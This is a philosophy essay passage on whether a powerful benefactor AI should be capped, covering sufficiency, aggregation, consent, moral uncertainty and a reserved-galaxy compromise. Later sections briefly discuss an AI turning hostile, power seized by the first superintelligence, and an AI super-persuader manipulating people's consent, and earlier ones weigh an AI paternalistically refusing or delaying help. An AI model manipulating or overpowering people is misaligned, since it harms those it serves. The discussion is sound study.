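Casal's own proposal, *Conservationist Sufficiency*, gives a more direct reason to stop. It holds that human need is our best excuse for damaging the environment and harming animals, and that we lose this excuse once everyone has enough. This would support a cap on how much of the Earth a benefactor AI may transform to make comfortable people more comfortable. The support is much weaker for a cap at the edge of the solar system, because most of the matter beyond it is probably lifeless, so a defender would need to value empty wilderness for its own sake. The proposal gives no reason to withhold a medicine that harms no other creature.

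*Limitarians* think there is also an upper limit on how much anyone should have. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* offers sufficientarians reasons to accept such a limit. Limitarians usually argue that very rich people gain too much political power, or that their surplus could meet other people's urgent needs. If a benefactor AI has already met those needs, only the argument about power still applies, and it supports limiting how much one person may own or control, but not limiting how healthy or happy everyone may be.

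Any sufficientarian also has to say where enough lies. Crisp suggested that 80 years of high-quality life might be enough, but he wrote for a world in which almost nobody lives past 110. Where others live for a thousand years, someone who dies at 80 has had 8 per cent of a normal life, the same share as a child of six has had today. A compassionate observer who knew this might well feel for her as we feel for the child. Crisp could answer that 80 good years remain good whatever other people have. That is true, but it no longer shows that she has had *enough*, since the observer's compassion was supposed to tell us that. (The claim that extra years simply stop adding value belongs to the full-cup view discussed earlier.)

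Frankfurt's standard is that someone has enough money if it is reasonable for her to be content without more. Here too, what is reasonable depends on what is possible. A dying man may reasonably accept his disease if it is incurable, but not if the AI is withholding a cure. The AI could also make people content with very little by altering their brains, but that would hardly show that they had enough.

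Casal cites research suggesting that, above some threshold, more resources don't make people more satisfied, and that satisfaction in North America apparently peaked in the 1950s. But this research is evidence about what money has bought so far, and a benefactor AI could offer things that no amount of money buys today, such as a healthy body at 150.

An account based on needs works better. If people need whatever protects them from serious harm, then having enough includes having food, safety and treatment for disease, and the standard needn't rise every time somebody invents a new pleasure. But ageing causes most of the serious harm that people in rich countries suffer, so a cap set at this level has to exempt medicine that would prevent ageing.

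### Many small claims against a few large ones

The objection to a scale cap depends on adding together what a vast number of people would gain. Casal notes that even if we give future people less weight, there may be a billion of them for each of us, so they could easily "outvote" us and require enormous sacrifices. Some philosophers would avoid this result by refusing to add up the claims of different people.

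John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) describes a drug that can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, because each of the six stands to lose one life and nobody stands to lose five. Applied to a cap, his argument implies that nobody suffers the astronomical loss, since each person loses no more than her own share.

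Most people think Taurek should save the five. T. M. Scanlon tried to allow for this without accepting that small benefits can add up to outweigh any large one. In his example, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is in severe pain. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left and that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

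Alex Voorhoeve turned this into a theory of *limited aggregation* in 2014. In his theory, we add up only the claims that are strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. A smaller claim is relevant if you could permissibly put your own interest of that size ahead of a stranger's larger one. You may keep your leg rather than lose it to save a stranger's life, but you may not let him die to spare yourself a headache. So enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

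This matters a great deal for very improbable benefits. Emma Curran argues that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk typically give future people only extremely weak claims to our help, because any one of them is so unlikely to benefit. In the earlier break-even calculation, a 100-year cap was worthwhile if it raised humanity's chance of success by about 8 in 100 million. For a future person who would live 80 years, that increase adds a little over three minutes of expected life. A patient who dies during the cap for want of a cure may lose decades. On the total view, the minutes easily outweigh those decades because so many people would gain them, but on limited aggregation they don't count at all against the patient's claim.

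Limited aggregation therefore counts against some caps as well as for them. It weakens both the demand to settle the stars at the expense of people alive now and Bostrom's case for making those people wait so that a vast future is slightly safer.

Curran's argument doesn't apply in the same way to a permanent cap, which may have a high probability of changing the future a lot. If the people a scale cap prevents from existing have claims, each might have a claim to a whole life. But far more people could exist than ever will, so lifting the cap gives any particular possible person almost no extra chance of being born. Their claims are tiny if we judge by each possible person's prospects beforehand, but enormous if we judge by the lives people would actually lead.

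Joe Horton has used the difference between prospects and outcomes to argue against limited aggregation altogether. In a simple version of his objection, ten million people have bad headaches, and a treatment would cure all the headaches but kill exactly one person, whom nobody can identify in advance. Most people would accept a one-in-ten-million risk of death to get rid of a bad headache, since they will drive to a pharmacy for a pill, so the treatment is good for each person if we judge it by prospects. But if we judge it by outcomes, limited aggregation forbids it, because one person dies so that others can avoid headaches.

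Its defenders have to refuse people something that each of them reasonably wants if they judge by outcomes, and if they judge by prospects, they have to accept a policy that is certain to kill someone to spare other people headaches. In the second case, they may also have to change their minds once they learn who will die. Horton concludes that we should aggregate everything. Defenders can instead accept one of these consequences, and many will find either more bearable than leaving Jones under the equipment. But a benefactor AI serving billions of people would face such choices constantly, so its designers would need to decide which consequence to accept.

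None of this supports a cap on medicine. In the earlier example, each person loses 1,300 years of life under the cap. Suppose a billion other people would prefer slower change because a rapid transition would make them uneasy for a year. Nobody could justifiably let a stranger lose 1,300 years to avoid a year of unease, so on Voorhoeve's test their claims are irrelevant to even one patient's. If Horton is right that we should add up all the claims, the cap is still worse by trillions of years. Only claims of a similar size could justify it, such as those of people whom the uncapped AI might kill.

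### Refusing to help and getting in the way

A defender of caps might say that an AI that holds back only fails to benefit people and doesn't harm them, and most of us think harming is worse. A bystander who cuts a rope that someone else has thrown to a drowning swimmer does something worse than a lifeguard who doesn't throw one.

An AI that limits only itself is failing to help, like the lifeguard who doesn't throw a rope. If it also shuts down people's own laboratories or turns back their ships, it is more like the bystander who cuts the rope. The same is true of a government that forbids somebody else's AI to cure disease. The designers of a capped AI are harder to classify. If they build a machine that can do only a little, they have failed to help. If they restrain a machine that would otherwise have saved people, they are closer to the bystander, though it may matter that the machine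 is theirs.

The lifeguard is also at fault. Her refusal is shocking because throwing the rope would have taken her almost no effort, and helping would be just as easy for the AI. Chappell suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing matters only because people usually find it easier to refrain from acting than to act. He imagines someone who would find it just as hard to leave a scheduled donation alone as to make one, and concludes that both demands on her are equally great. If he is right, an AI that finds everything easy has no special permission to do nothing. Philosophers who consider the distinction basic won't accept this, but most of them accept a duty to rescue people when it is easy.

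That duty has limits. Curing a fatal disease is a rescue, but making a healthy, happy woman's life ten times as happy is not, and it is harder to say that she has a right to it. The distinction between harming and failing to benefit can therefore give some support to a high welfare cap that exempts medicine and binds only the AI. A consequentialist will still ask why the AI shouldn't help her, even if she has no right to the help.

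### Caps that people choose and caps that others impose

Someone who turns down the AI's help has no grounds for complaint if it leaves her alone. Doctors respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment, even when the treatment would save her life. Groups can refuse too. For example, a town could ask the AI to stay out of its orchestra, and anyone who wanted perfect performances could listen to them elsewhere. An AI that helps only when asked respects such choices without limiting what other people may have.

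A vote can pass without everyone's consent. Suppose ten billion people vote on whether the AI should stop extending lives at 100, and 90 per cent vote yes. The billion who voted no then lose treatment they asked for. A majority can reasonably decide matters that people have to settle together, such as how fast a city changes or who may use the Moon. It is much less clear that a majority can give up someone else's medicine on her behalf when her treatment doesn't affect theirs.

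People also change their minds. A man who agrees at 30 to a limit of 100 years may ask for more at 99. Holding him to the limit would be like keeping Ulysses tied to the mast, as he had asked, while the Sirens sang, but with two differences. Ulysses knew that the song would distort his judgement, whereas a wish to go on living at 99 isn't obviously a distortion. Ulysses also expected to regain his judgement once the ship had passed, but the man will be dead and unable to be grateful that he was held to the limit. One generation's consent also can't bind later generations.

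Yudkowsky worried that an overwhelmingly powerful helper would leave people no room to make their own lives. If a competent adult has considered this and still asks for more help, refusing her for that reason is *paternalistic*, since it overrides her choice for her own good. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to compel her.

If you ask a friend to write your novel and she declines because you would learn more by writing it yourself, she hasn't forced you to do anything, and you can ask someone else. But if only one benefactor AI exists and it prevents anyone from building another, its refusal has much the same effect as a prohibition. A cap based on people's own good is therefore easier to justify when they can get help elsewhere.

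The AI could also delay instead of refusing. If someone asked it to alter her mind beyond recognition, it could make sure she understood the change and ask her to wait a year, which respects her judgement more than a refusal does. But the delay has to be short compared with the time she has left, so a year would be too long for a patient with a month to live.

Sometimes the AI has a reason to refuse that isn't paternalistic, because the request would affect other people. If it made one person a million times as intelligent as everyone else, she would have power over all of them. The AI could refuse for their sake, however carefully she had thought about her request. This reason wouldn't apply to curing her arthritis, because the cure would give her no such power.

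Requests to settle other stars fall in between. The first ships might claim resources that other people, including some not yet born, would also want a say in. The AI could fairly make the settlers wait while people agreed on how to share those resources. The case for waiting would weaken if everyone else refused to negotiate.

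## Choosing a cap under moral uncertainty

Someone who has weighed all six premises may still not know which are true. She might think it 95 per cent likely that people need only enough, and 5 per cent likely that the total view is right. A temporary cap would give her time to learn more, but philosophers have argued about population ethics for decades without settling it, so she may have to choose while still unsure.

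### Weighing theories by how likely they are

A cyclist locks her bike even if the chance of theft that day is below 5 per cent, because losing the bike would be much worse than having to lock it. Greaves and Ord use this example in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017) to explain how we might handle moral doubt. A theory that is probably false can still deserve attention if ignoring it would be a terrible mistake were it true.

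The general rule is *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*, the subject of a chapter in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strongly that theory favours choosing it. For each option, we multiply this by our confidence in the theory and add the results for all the theories we take seriously, then pick the option with the highest total. In the example below, the cap is slightly better on the sufficiency view because it spares people some upheaval.

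| Option | Sufficiency view (95% likely) | Total view (5% likely) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| No cap | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |

She should therefore leave the AI uncapped, although she is 95 per cent sure that the cap is better. Her 5 per cent confidence in the total view is enough because the stakes are 100 times as large on that view as on the sufficiency view, and they need only be more than 19 times as large. If the cap forfeits 10²² common-sense utopias on the total view and saves less than one on the sufficiency view, a confidence of one in a billion billion in the total view would be enough to reject the cap.

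She could instead follow whichever theory she finds most likely, which would favour the cap. Greaves and Ord object that someone who gives her favourite theory only a 10 per cent chance of being true might choose an option that she is 90 per cent sure is much worse. The result also depends on how she counts theories. If she splits the sufficiency view into 20 equally likely versions with different thresholds, each gets 4.75 per cent and the total view becomes her favourite, although she has learned nothing new.

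### How the total view wins in large populations

Greaves and Ord applied this rule to someone who divides her confidence between the total view and several rivals, including average, variable-value and person-affecting theories. In one of their cases, people alive now can make a sacrifice to settle other planets. On the total view, the case for settlement grows without limit as the number of planets rises. On a person-affecting view, the case against settlement is that sacrifice, which stays the same however many planets there are. On the average view, the case against settlement is also limited. So if she has any confidence in the total view, settlement is the better choice when the number of planets is large enough.

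Even with fairly modest numbers, the total view can outweigh a person-affecting view that we consider much more likely. Suppose people settle 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in our galaxy. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of Earth's population, with half the quality of life. To make this possible, everyone on Earth accepts a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a century. The gain on the total view is then 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, the ratio would still be 50, so 5 per cent confidence in the total view would outweigh 95 per cent confidence in the person-affecting view.

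The same reasoning can support a temporary cap. In another of their examples, people give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity can expect another million years if it avoids that extinction, with seven billion people in each century, someone should accept this sacrifice even if she finds the total view only about a hundredth as likely as the person-affecting one. A brief speed cap could easily reduce the risk by that much without reducing people's lifetime welfare by more than 0.1 per cent.

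Critical-level theories complicate the result. Someone with 40 per cent confidence in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical-level theory should act as if she had 50 per cent confidence in a theory whose critical level is a fifth as high. If the settlers' welfare would fall below this lower level, a large population counts against expansion. The total view also need not outweigh a view on which suffering matters far more than happiness, because each new settlement would bring some suffering.

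### Whether the largest numbers should win

Many people will think something has gone wrong if a theory can outweigh others merely because it puts the stakes higher. The stakes are also hard to compare, because theories don't come with a common unit of value. Greaves and Ord compare four people with welfare 50 and sixteen people with welfare 25. The larger group is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so it seems to be the better choice if the two theories are equally likely. But the average view doesn't require us to write the difference as 25. We could multiply all its values by a million without changing any of its rankings, and then the smaller group would be the better choice.

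One solution is to start with something that is good according to each of the theories. An extra year of good life for a living patient is good on both the total view and a presentist view, so we can give that year the same value on each and calculate all other values from it. Greaves and Ord used this method in their numerical examples. The method favours the total view because that view includes so many more people.

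Another solution is to give each theory equal influence by adjusting its scale, for example by setting the gap between its best and worst options at 1. In the example with the table, the cap then scores 0.95 and no cap scores 0.05. But the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the designers could also scrap the AI and leave billions of people in poverty, which both views rank last or joint last. This option scores −990 on the sufficiency view and about 0 on the total view. The difference between capping and not capping is now only a hundredth of the sufficiency view's range, so no cap scores about 0.99, which is higher than the cap's 0.95.

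We could avoid this by adjusting each theory's scale over all possible options, though it is hard to say what those options are. We could also equalize the *variance*, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread, instead of the range. Greaves and Ord conclude that the total view can still outweigh the other theories on some of these methods, but that this is much harder, and they don't claim it would happen in realistic cases.

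Greaves and Ord also discuss an awkward consequence of their result. The total view implies what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness may have to act on a similar conclusion even if she is nearly certain it is false. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would rather give up that rule. But they point out that on most rival theories the smaller population is only modestly better, while on the total view the larger one can be better by any amount. This explains how it could be reasonable to act on the conclusion without believing it, but it won't reassure someone who already distrusts arguments that rely on large numbers.

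### A parliament of theories

Bostrom has proposed handling moral doubt with an imaginary *moral parliament*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is, and the delegates bargain and then vote. A simple majority would let the sufficiency view's 95 delegates ignore the other five. To prevent this, the delegates can bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the seats. Both sides then have a reason to look for a compromise they prefer to the lottery.

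Suppose they consider capping the AI within the Milky Way and leaving it free everywhere else. The table scores each arrangement from 0 to 1 on each view.

| Arrangement | Sufficiency view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| Cap everywhere | 1 | About 0 |
| No cap anywhere | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery, 95 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cap in the Milky Way only | 0.98 | 0.999999999 |

Both sets of delegates prefer the last arrangement to the lottery. It loses only about a billionth of the available power, and people who want an ordinary life with enough for everyone can still have one. The 0.98 is a guess that allows for some unease about what happens elsewhere. If that unease brought the score below 0.95, the sufficiency delegates would refuse, and the others would have to offer them a larger reserve or more say over what the AI does outside it.

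Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness might not leave even the Milky Way alone. Bostrom estimates that machinery around one star could run 10²⁵ minds, which is 10¹⁴ times the population of common-sense utopia. If simulated people count and each life has the same value on both views, 5 per cent confidence in the total view is enough to justify using the Sun for computing. Anyone attracted to the compromise therefore needs a bargaining approach, or a limit on how far one theory can outweigh the others.

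### Reserving a galaxy

Bostrom discusses a similar arrangement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines that the morally best thing an AI could do is to turn all accessible matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, leaving nothing for us. He suggests we could let it convert almost everything and keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. He would be inclined to prefer this, even though it falls slightly short of the morally best outcome.

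The compromise separates how people live, including how fast their world changes and how much the AI does for them, from what happens to matter that nobody is using. A single cap covers both, but most of the reasons for a cap concern how people live, while nearly all the astronomical waste comes from the unused matter. People living in the reserve could still accept medicine, and anyone who wanted more could leave.

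*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives a general argument for dividing resources in this way. Some values are *resource-satiable*, meaning that a modest amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely. For example, if the world economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, 5 per cent of it would pay everybody $40,000 a year. If a state could end world poverty with 0.1 per cent of its income, giving that much would do most of the good available, and giving ten times as much would add far less. The paper calls this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

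A life with enough, a protected Earth and a society that changes slowly are satiable values: they can be fully met with limited resources. A civilisation that controls 20 billion galaxies could provide all three with a tiny fraction of what it has. Bostrom and colleagues think moral uncertainty is one reason to do so. A ruler who gives even a slight probability to a moral claim should honour it when that takes almost none of the ruler's resources.

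The argument also works in reverse. If people in the reserve have everything they want from the universe, they lose nothing by letting others use the rest. Someone who insisted on a cap everywhere would deny supporters of the total view resources that are enormously valuable on their view and worthless on hers.

### Trading with other possible universes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, has argued that concern about astronomical waste might undermine itself. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) summarizes his argument, which starts from our uncertainty about how much life the universe can support.

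A moral parliament might think it equally likely that it lives in an ordinary universe or in one that could support 10¹⁰⁰ times as many lives. If the total view's delegates control 5 per cent of the resources in either case, they could offer to give up their whole share in the ordinary universe in return for one extra percentage point in the large one. This is an excellent trade on the total view, because nearly all the expected value is in the large universe. Delegates who care about a fixed number of living people should accept too, since they gain five points in the ordinary universe and lose one in the large one. The total view would then have no influence if the universe turned out to be ordinary.

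Nobody made this deal, but Dai suggested that it might still be rational to act as if we had, because we should have made it before we knew what kind of universe we were in. A parliament that refuses all such trades may end up with a policy that every delegate considered worse beforehand. But someone who learns that the universe is ordinary may reasonably ask why she should give something up for a promise that nobody made, when she can't get the benefit anywhere. Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument.

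Even if Dai's argument works, it does little to justify a cap on settling the cosmos. The other delegates would then control all the resources, but if their values are satiable, they have no use for most of the galaxies. Unless they object to settlement itself, they could let the total view's delegates have those galaxies without losing anything they value. The argument does more to weaken claims that compete with the needs of living people, such as a demand that they delay their own cures to make a vast future slightly safer.

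*Beyond Astronomical Waste* then considers a possibility with even higher stakes. We might be living in a simulation inside a much richer universe, and our descendants might find a way to leave it or to influence what happens outside. If so, someone who maximized expected choiceworthiness might want to use our galaxies to search for a way to do this instead of filling them with good lives. Dai isn't sure whether this amounts to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your money by promising an absurdly large reward that you can't quite rule out. Anyone who rejects a cap because so much is at stake has to accept that the same reasoning could override her own plans if even more were at stake elsewhere.

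### When trade makes the future mostly great

Unlike a parliament in one person's head, people and governments can break their promises. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people with different values could reach a *mostly-great* future, one at least half as good as the best feasible future. They suggest it might be enough for some people to find the right moral view and trade with the rest. They see no reason to think people with the right view would be more likely to win a fight, so they expect a future of little value if nobody compromises.

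Suppose the right view is linear, and the people who hold it control a tenth of all resources. If everyone else does worthless things with the other nine-tenths, the future has 10 per cent of its possible value. But if the others care mainly about what happens near home, they may swap their distant galaxies for a little more land and influence on Earth. The minority could then control nearly everything that matters on its view, and the future would have most of its possible value.

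Trade achieves much less if the others also have linear values, for instance if they want to fill as many galaxies as possible with monuments. They have no galaxies they would readily give up, so the minority just keeps its tenth. The future can still be mostly great if the same resources can serve both groups' values at once. If a civilisation of happy monument-builders is 95 per cent as good as the best use of a galaxy on each view, both groups should prefer building it everywhere, because dividing the galaxies would give the majority only 90 per cent of what it wants and the minority only 10 per cent.

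Threats can ruin either kind of bargain, and Moorhouse and MacAskill treat them as a separate problem. Someone who wants a larger share might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless those who care most about suffering give way. If they refuse and she carries out the threat, the result may be much worse than no trade. On a view that puts separate ceilings on goods and bads, one star system of misery could halve the value of an otherwise excellent future. If they give in, others learn that threats work. A division of the galaxies therefore needs a way to prevent such threats, which may require restricting what anyone can build even in the uncapped region.

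Concentrated power is another obstacle, because those who hold it don't have to trade with people who have nothing to offer. Bostrom and colleagues list several ways advanced AI could concentrate power. Machines might replace most workers, so that income goes to whoever owns the machines, and automated police might let a government ignore public opinion. The first group to build a superintelligence might also come to control everything, and a reserve would then exist only if that group happened to be generous. If many groups with different values share power instead, each can protect at least a small part of what it cares about.

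Even willing trades may be unfair. A benefactor AI that negotiated the division of the universe with ordinary people might well be what Bostrom and colleagues call a *super-persuader*, an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest treating a person's consent as valid only if she has a capable AI adviser of her own or an AI guardian has approved the deal.

### Who would run the uncapped part

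The AI running the rest of the universe would have about a billion times as much power as the reserve. If that AI turned hostile, a boundary around the Milky Way would not protect the people inside. The compromise therefore does nothing to address Heitzig's worry about an AI that optimizes an imperfect measure of the good. The compromise can begin only once people have good reason to trust the AI without a cap, and until then they would need a temporary cap everywhere.

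Politics could also endanger the reserve. If everyone had an equal vote, the people outside would outvote its hundred billion inhabitants in every election, and digital minds could copy themselves to gain more votes. Bostrom and colleagues mention a rule under which anyone who creates a new mind has to share her vote with it. The reserve would then keep its initial share of the votes. It could also have rights that no majority can remove, though someone would still have to enforce them against the majority.

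Mistakes in the uncapped region may be worse than waste. If the AI fills a galaxy with something worthless, the loss is as great as if the galaxy had stayed empty forever, whereas a galaxy left empty for now can still be put to good use later. An AI that fills galaxies with misery does far more harm than one that leaves them alone. Bostrom and colleagues call the mistreatment of sentient digital minds *mind crime*, and explain that people might miss it because such minds could suffer inside a processor without a face or a voice to show it, and because it may not be clear what counts as mistreating them. Such minds may also take so few resources to make that one careless operator could create billions.

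A rough calculation shows how confident a designer should be of a good outcome before leaving the region uncapped. MacAskill tentatively estimates, in draft work, that bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. Suppose settling the other galaxies leads either to a vast amount of happiness or to as much suffering. Settlement is then better than leaving them empty if the chance of suffering is below 20 per cent at a weight of four, or below about 9 per cent at a weight of ten. MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods, and suffering might be a small part of a mixed future. But a designer who couldn't tell whether the risk was nearer 1 per cent or 30 per cent would have a good reason to keep the galaxies empty until she could.

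*Beyond Astronomical Waste* points out that experience may never correct mistakes in philosophy. A civilisation could settle the galaxies exactly as planned without ever learning that it had misunderstood why they were worth settling. Dai would like AIs to become better at philosophy as their other abilities grow, so that they can correct their users' errors instead of merely deferring to them. In the uncapped region, that would require an AI willing to tell the founders they were wrong and founders who had agreed in advance to listen.

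### People who want the cosmos left alone

Bostrom and colleagues recommend setting resources aside for satiable values only when those values have some support and no direct opposition. The reserve fits this condition, since few people would object to it except for the resources it uses. The rest of the bargain fits less well, because someone who thinks lifeless worlds have value of their own objects to settling them even if she loses nothing by it, and a generous reserve doesn't resolve her objection.

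How much she has to give up depends on what she values. If she wants some wilderness to survive, a few million untouched galaxies might satisfy her while taking almost nothing from anyone else. If she wants the night sky to stay as it is, she has less reason to object to settling distant galaxies, because the view from Earth would take so long to change. Ships would need more than a billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away, and light from anything they built there would take at least another billion years to reach Earth.

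She may instead believe that every untouched world matters equally. Her objection then grows with the number of worlds settled, so settling more of them wouldn't be enough to outweigh it. The two sides could divide the galaxies, perhaps in proportion to how likely each view seems. If her view had a 10 per cent chance of being right, a tenth of the galaxies would stay empty, and according to the total view, a tenth of the value would be lost instead of nearly all of it.

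No division of the galaxies will satisfy someone who thinks that settling even one distant world would be a desecration. She can accept a delay, or a rule that settlers must survey each world for life before they touch it, but only as second best. A parliament would have to outvote her or let her veto the settlement of 20 billion galaxies.
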